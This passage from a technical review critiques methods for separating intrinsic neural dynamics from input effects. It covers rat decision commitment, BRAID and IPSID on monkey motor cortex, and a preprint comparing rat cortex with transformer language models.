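FINDR doesn't give a clear reason either, because the two analyses may agree less closely than their shared vocabulary suggests. When Luo and colleagues describe the later period as dominated by intrinsic dynamics, they mean that these dynamics move the state faster than the clicks do. The eigenvalues of $A$ measure how long a disturbance lasts. A state that moves quickly towards an attractor has fast intrinsic dynamics but small eigenvalues, whereas a perfect accumulator has an eigenvalue of 1 and doesn't move without input.

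So the weaker input operator bears most directly on commitment, but its size is hard to compare between the two periods because the units of the fitted hidden state depend on the data. Suppose that the variance of activity doubles after commitment, because the trajectories for left and right choices have moved apart, but a click still moves the activity by the same amount. The fitted $B$ then shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt 2$ and the Gramian halves, which is about the size of the reported fall. A better check would be to calculate the response to a click in the coordinates of the recording ($CB$, $CAB$ and so on), which doesn't depend on the units of the hidden state. Rescaling the two periods to the same variance wouldn't solve the problem, since it would also change the measured effect of a click.

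### Two definitions of commitment

The two papers use the name nTc for different things. Luo and colleagues infer nTc separately for each trial, while Huang and colleagues define it as the time when the trial-averaged trajectory bends most sharply. In their summary for the Kempner Institute, Huang and colleagues mark the same point as the moment when the animal has effectively committed, without mentioning the bend.

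Luo and colleagues also measured the sharpest bend, but they used it to divide the average trajectory into periods, not to find when a rat had decided. They argue that the smooth bend may come from averaging over abrupt turns at different times. Splitting the trials at one common time therefore puts some activity from before the decision into the "after" period and some activity from after the decision into the "before" period. The split also includes the roughly 65 percent of trials on which the original model couldn't identify a commitment.

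Mixing the periods in this way would usually make a real difference look smaller, so it is unlikely to explain the whole result. But the comparison is then between early and late parts of the stimulus, which also differ in other ways, such as how soon the rat will move.

*The Internal Dynamics of Decisions* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, comes closer to the right test. It applies the same kind of subspace fit to all 115 sessions and aligns the activity to each trial's nTc. The largest eigenvalue of $A$ rose from about 0.90 per 25-millisecond bin before commitment to about 0.93 afterwards. From one window before commitment to one after it, the median change per session was an increase of 0.016, and the eigenvalue rose in 75 of the 115 sessions.

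The evidence is weaker when the rat is the unit of analysis, as it should be if sessions from the same rat are similar. A model that allows for differences between rats gave an average rise of 0.031, with a 95 percent interval from −0.007 to 0.070. The rise was larger around commitment than around the start of the stimulus, but the interval for that difference also included zero when rats were resampled. These results give some support for longer-lasting dynamics after commitment, but not enough to treat the change as established.

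The preprint found no corresponding fall in the influence of the input. The input alone explained 5.5 percent of the variance in the next state before commitment and 7.4 percent after it. This doesn't directly contradict a weaker $B$, because the input in this analysis included the running difference between left and right clicks. That difference still predicts which way the rat has decided, even when new clicks no longer have an effect. A regression on new clicks alone, aligned to the nTc, would be more informative.

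### What smoothing and three dimensions can do

Huang and colleagues smoothed the spike counts by averaging each bin with earlier ones, using Gaussian weights with a standard deviation of 250 milliseconds, which is long for a stimulus that lasts at most a second. This filter gives independent noise a correlation of about 0.89 between successive bins, so a neuron with no memory would appear to keep about 89% of its activity from one bin to the next.

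The filter is the same for both periods, so this effect alone wouldn't create a difference between them. But the filter pushes both sets of eigenvalues towards its own, much as a shared input does. It also carries activity across the boundary, since about 40 percent of a smoothed value 200 milliseconds after the split comes from before the split. Just after the first click, the smoothed activity still mostly reflects the time before the stimulus, so the response seems to build up slowly. This affects the early period more than the late one and could be mistaken for a change in the dynamics.

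Reducing the activity to three dimensions with Isomap adds another difficulty. Subspace identification can recover hidden variables in a linear system, but Isomap is nonlinear. A click that always changes the neurons' firing by the same amount may move the Isomap coordinates by different amounts, depending on the state when the click arrives. If the state occupies different regions before and after commitment, the fitted $B$ can change even if the neurons' response to clicks doesn't.

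*The Internal Dynamics of Decisions* gives a reason for caution by testing the subspace fit on simulated random recurrent networks with known dynamics. With the full state available, the estimate of the largest eigenvalue was within 0.035 of the correct value. After a reduction to eight principal components, the estimate became unreliable, especially when all units shared a low-dimensional input. The rat analysis also has a low-dimensional input, with two click channels, and uses only three dimensions. The preprint's own rat analysis uses eight components, so it interprets only the direction of changes within a session, not the size of the eigenvalues.

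When Huang and colleagues repeated their analysis with DMDc, the results were not similar. They attribute this almost entirely to unrecorded neurons, which distort DMDc's estimate of the input operator. That explanation is reasonable for $B$ but less convincing for $A$, because DMDc still separated the intrinsic dynamics fairly well in their simulations of partly observed networks. One way to decide between the methods would be to generate artificial recordings from the models that Luo and colleagues fitted, which contain a known switch, and then apply the same smoothing, Isomap reduction and fits to them.

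The controllability energy fell significantly in all four rats. It would fall in all four by chance about one time in 16, so this is encouraging but not decisive. The tests within each rat use more data, but they treat the "before" and "after" fits as unrelated groups, even though each session contributes one fit to each group.

### Separating measured inputs within one recording

InputDSA is designed for comparing systems. Other methods are meant to describe the intrinsic dynamics in a single recording as accurately as possible, which is also necessary before comparing that recording with anything. IPSID, a linear method that Vahidi and colleagues introduced in 2024, fits neural activity, behaviour and measured inputs together. Like N4SID, it uses projections, but it prioritises the part of the state related to behaviour.

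BRAID is the nonlinear successor. Its main addition deals with a problem that arises whenever a model estimates a hidden state from noisy measurements. Take a unit that keeps 0.9 of its activity, and a filter that corrects its estimate $\hat x$ by 0.4 of the error after each measurement $y$:

$$\hat x(t+1) = 0.9\,\hat x(t) + 0.4\,\big(y(t) - \hat x(t)\big) = 0.5\,\hat x(t) + 0.4\,y(t).$$

A network that learns only to predict the next measurement could learn the 0.5, which belongs to the filter, instead of the 0.9. A formula converts one into the other for linear systems, but no general formula exists for nonlinear systems. BRAID therefore trains a second network to forecast several steps ahead from the estimated state and the inputs, without new neural measurements. Over those steps, only the intrinsic dynamics and the inputs can determine how the state changes.

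In one set of simulations, behaviour depended nonlinearly on the state. BRAID's predictions of behaviour correlated with the true values at 0.870, almost as well as those of the true model (0.874). IPSID, which includes the input but is linear, reached 0.457, and DPAD, a nonlinear method without inputs, reached 0.496. For neural activity, the correlations were 0.891 for BRAID, 0.890 for IPSID and 0.377 for DPAD. Leaving out the input therefore lowered the correlation more for neural activity than for behaviour, and neural predictions are where confusing input with intrinsic dynamics should cause errors.

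For the recordings from a reaching monkey's motor cortex, Vahidi and colleagues used the target's location as the input. The table gives the correlation between forecasts 200 milliseconds ahead and the recorded values, for models with 16 and 64 state variables. U-BRAID is a version of BRAID that doesn't prioritise behaviour, and mmPLRNN is a recurrent network built from piecewise-linear functions.

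| Method | Input included | Behaviour, 16 | Behaviour, 64 | Neural activity, 16 | Neural activity, 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRAID | Yes | 0.804 | 0.797 | 0.327 | 0.412 |
| Linear BRAID | Yes | 0.745 | 0.741 | 0.177 | 0.378 |
| U-BRAID | Yes | 0.766 | 0.805 | 0.409 | 0.419 |
| mmPLRNN | Yes | 0.685 | 0.733 | 0.316 | 0.357 |
| DPAD | No | 0.671 | 0.735 | 0.207 | 0.361 |

BRAID beat DPAD in every column, but the input isn't the only difference between the two methods. DPAD also isn't trained to forecast several steps ahead. Vahidi and colleagues made a cleaner comparison with another method, TNDM, which predicted behaviour significantly better when they added the target location to it.

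That improvement is ambiguous because the target shows where the hand is about to go, so it can help predict the movement even if the model of the cortex is no better. Vahidi and colleagues reduce this problem in BRAID by first replacing the behaviour with the part of it that neural activity can predict. Forecasts of neural activity are better evidence, and on these BRAID's advantage over DPAD shrinks from 0.12 with 16 state variables to 0.05 with 64. With 16 state variables, linear BRAID did worse than DPAD even though it has the input.

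A model can also forecast well but separate input from intrinsic dynamics incorrectly, as the example of the unstable variable and its controller showed. Vahidi and colleagues acknowledge that many nonlinear models may explain the same data equally well, and that unmeasured inputs can still affect the dynamics BRAID identifies as intrinsic. The version that worked best on the monkey data had nonlinear readouts. If its recurrent part is linear, one could compare its eigenvalues between animals in the usual way, but the reaching data come from a single monkey.

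### Networks compared with brains

Codol, Krishna and colleagues compared recordings from the motor cortex of monkeys with networks trained to control movement, some by reinforcement learning and others by supervised learning. They conclude in *Brain-like neural dynamics for behavioral control develop through reinforcement learning* (2024) that reinforcement learning produces the more brain-like dynamics. Huang and colleagues list this study among the applications of DSA, which has no term for inputs.

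The omission matters if the controllers receive sensory feedback, for the same reason as with the plume agents. A network could score as closer to the cortex because its feedback resembles the monkey's, even if its recurrent connections work differently. Giving both kinds of network the same recorded feedback would again help, but fitting the inputs explicitly would need a surrogate input for the monkey.

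In the rat study, Luo and colleagues made a different kind of comparison, in which the model includes the inputs. They tested three existing accounts of how a network could make decisions. In two of them, each choice has an attractor, and evidence moves the state along the line between the two attractors. In the third, which comes from trained recurrent networks, evidence enters at an angle to a line attractor, and the intrinsic dynamics then turn the state towards the line attractor. The team built a version of FINDR that could represent only these three mechanisms, with nine parameters for the dynamics, and fitted it to the same spikes and clicks.

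The unrestricted version predicted average firing rates on new trials significantly better than the restricted version across 27 sessions. The trained-network account can also produce bent average trajectories, but it predicts an early turn, because the intrinsic dynamics act as soon as the state leaves the line. In the rats, the state followed the direction of the input for longer. This difference in timing is more useful than a similarity score because it identifies what the network model gets wrong. One caveat is that the restricted version failed to recover one of the three mechanisms from artificial data under the settings used for the main comparison. A second setting recovered it but fitted the rats' activity even less well.

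*The Internal Dynamics of Decisions* extends the comparison to five transformer language models, which process text through a stack of layers without recurrent connections. It treats successive words or word pieces as time steps and the activity at one layer as the state. It then measures how much of the next state the input explains alone, and how much more of it the input and present state explain together.

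In the orbitofrontal cortex of rats deciding how long to wait for a reward, the input explained 10 percent of the variance and the present state explained a further 73 percent. In the language models, the input explained 48 to 56 percent and the state a further 26 to 33 percent. At first sight, the cortex is driven mostly by its own dynamics, while the language models are driven mostly by their input.

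But the rat analysis used two input variables and the language-model analysis used eight. When the preprint re-examined two of the language models with two input variables, the input's share fell to about 20 percent, and these models also counted as dominated by their own dynamics. Expanding the rats' input to eight variables raised its share only to 14 percent, so the input's share was still smaller in the rats when both analyses used the same number of variables.

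The eight input variables aren't equivalent for the language models and the rats, however. For the language models, they summarize the actual input. For the rats, they are all functions of the time and value of an offered reward, and they leave out everything that other brain regions send to the recorded neurons. If such a signal changes slowly, the analysis counts it as the brain's own dynamics. The difference between 10 and 50 percent may therefore reflect how much of each system's input the researchers could measure.
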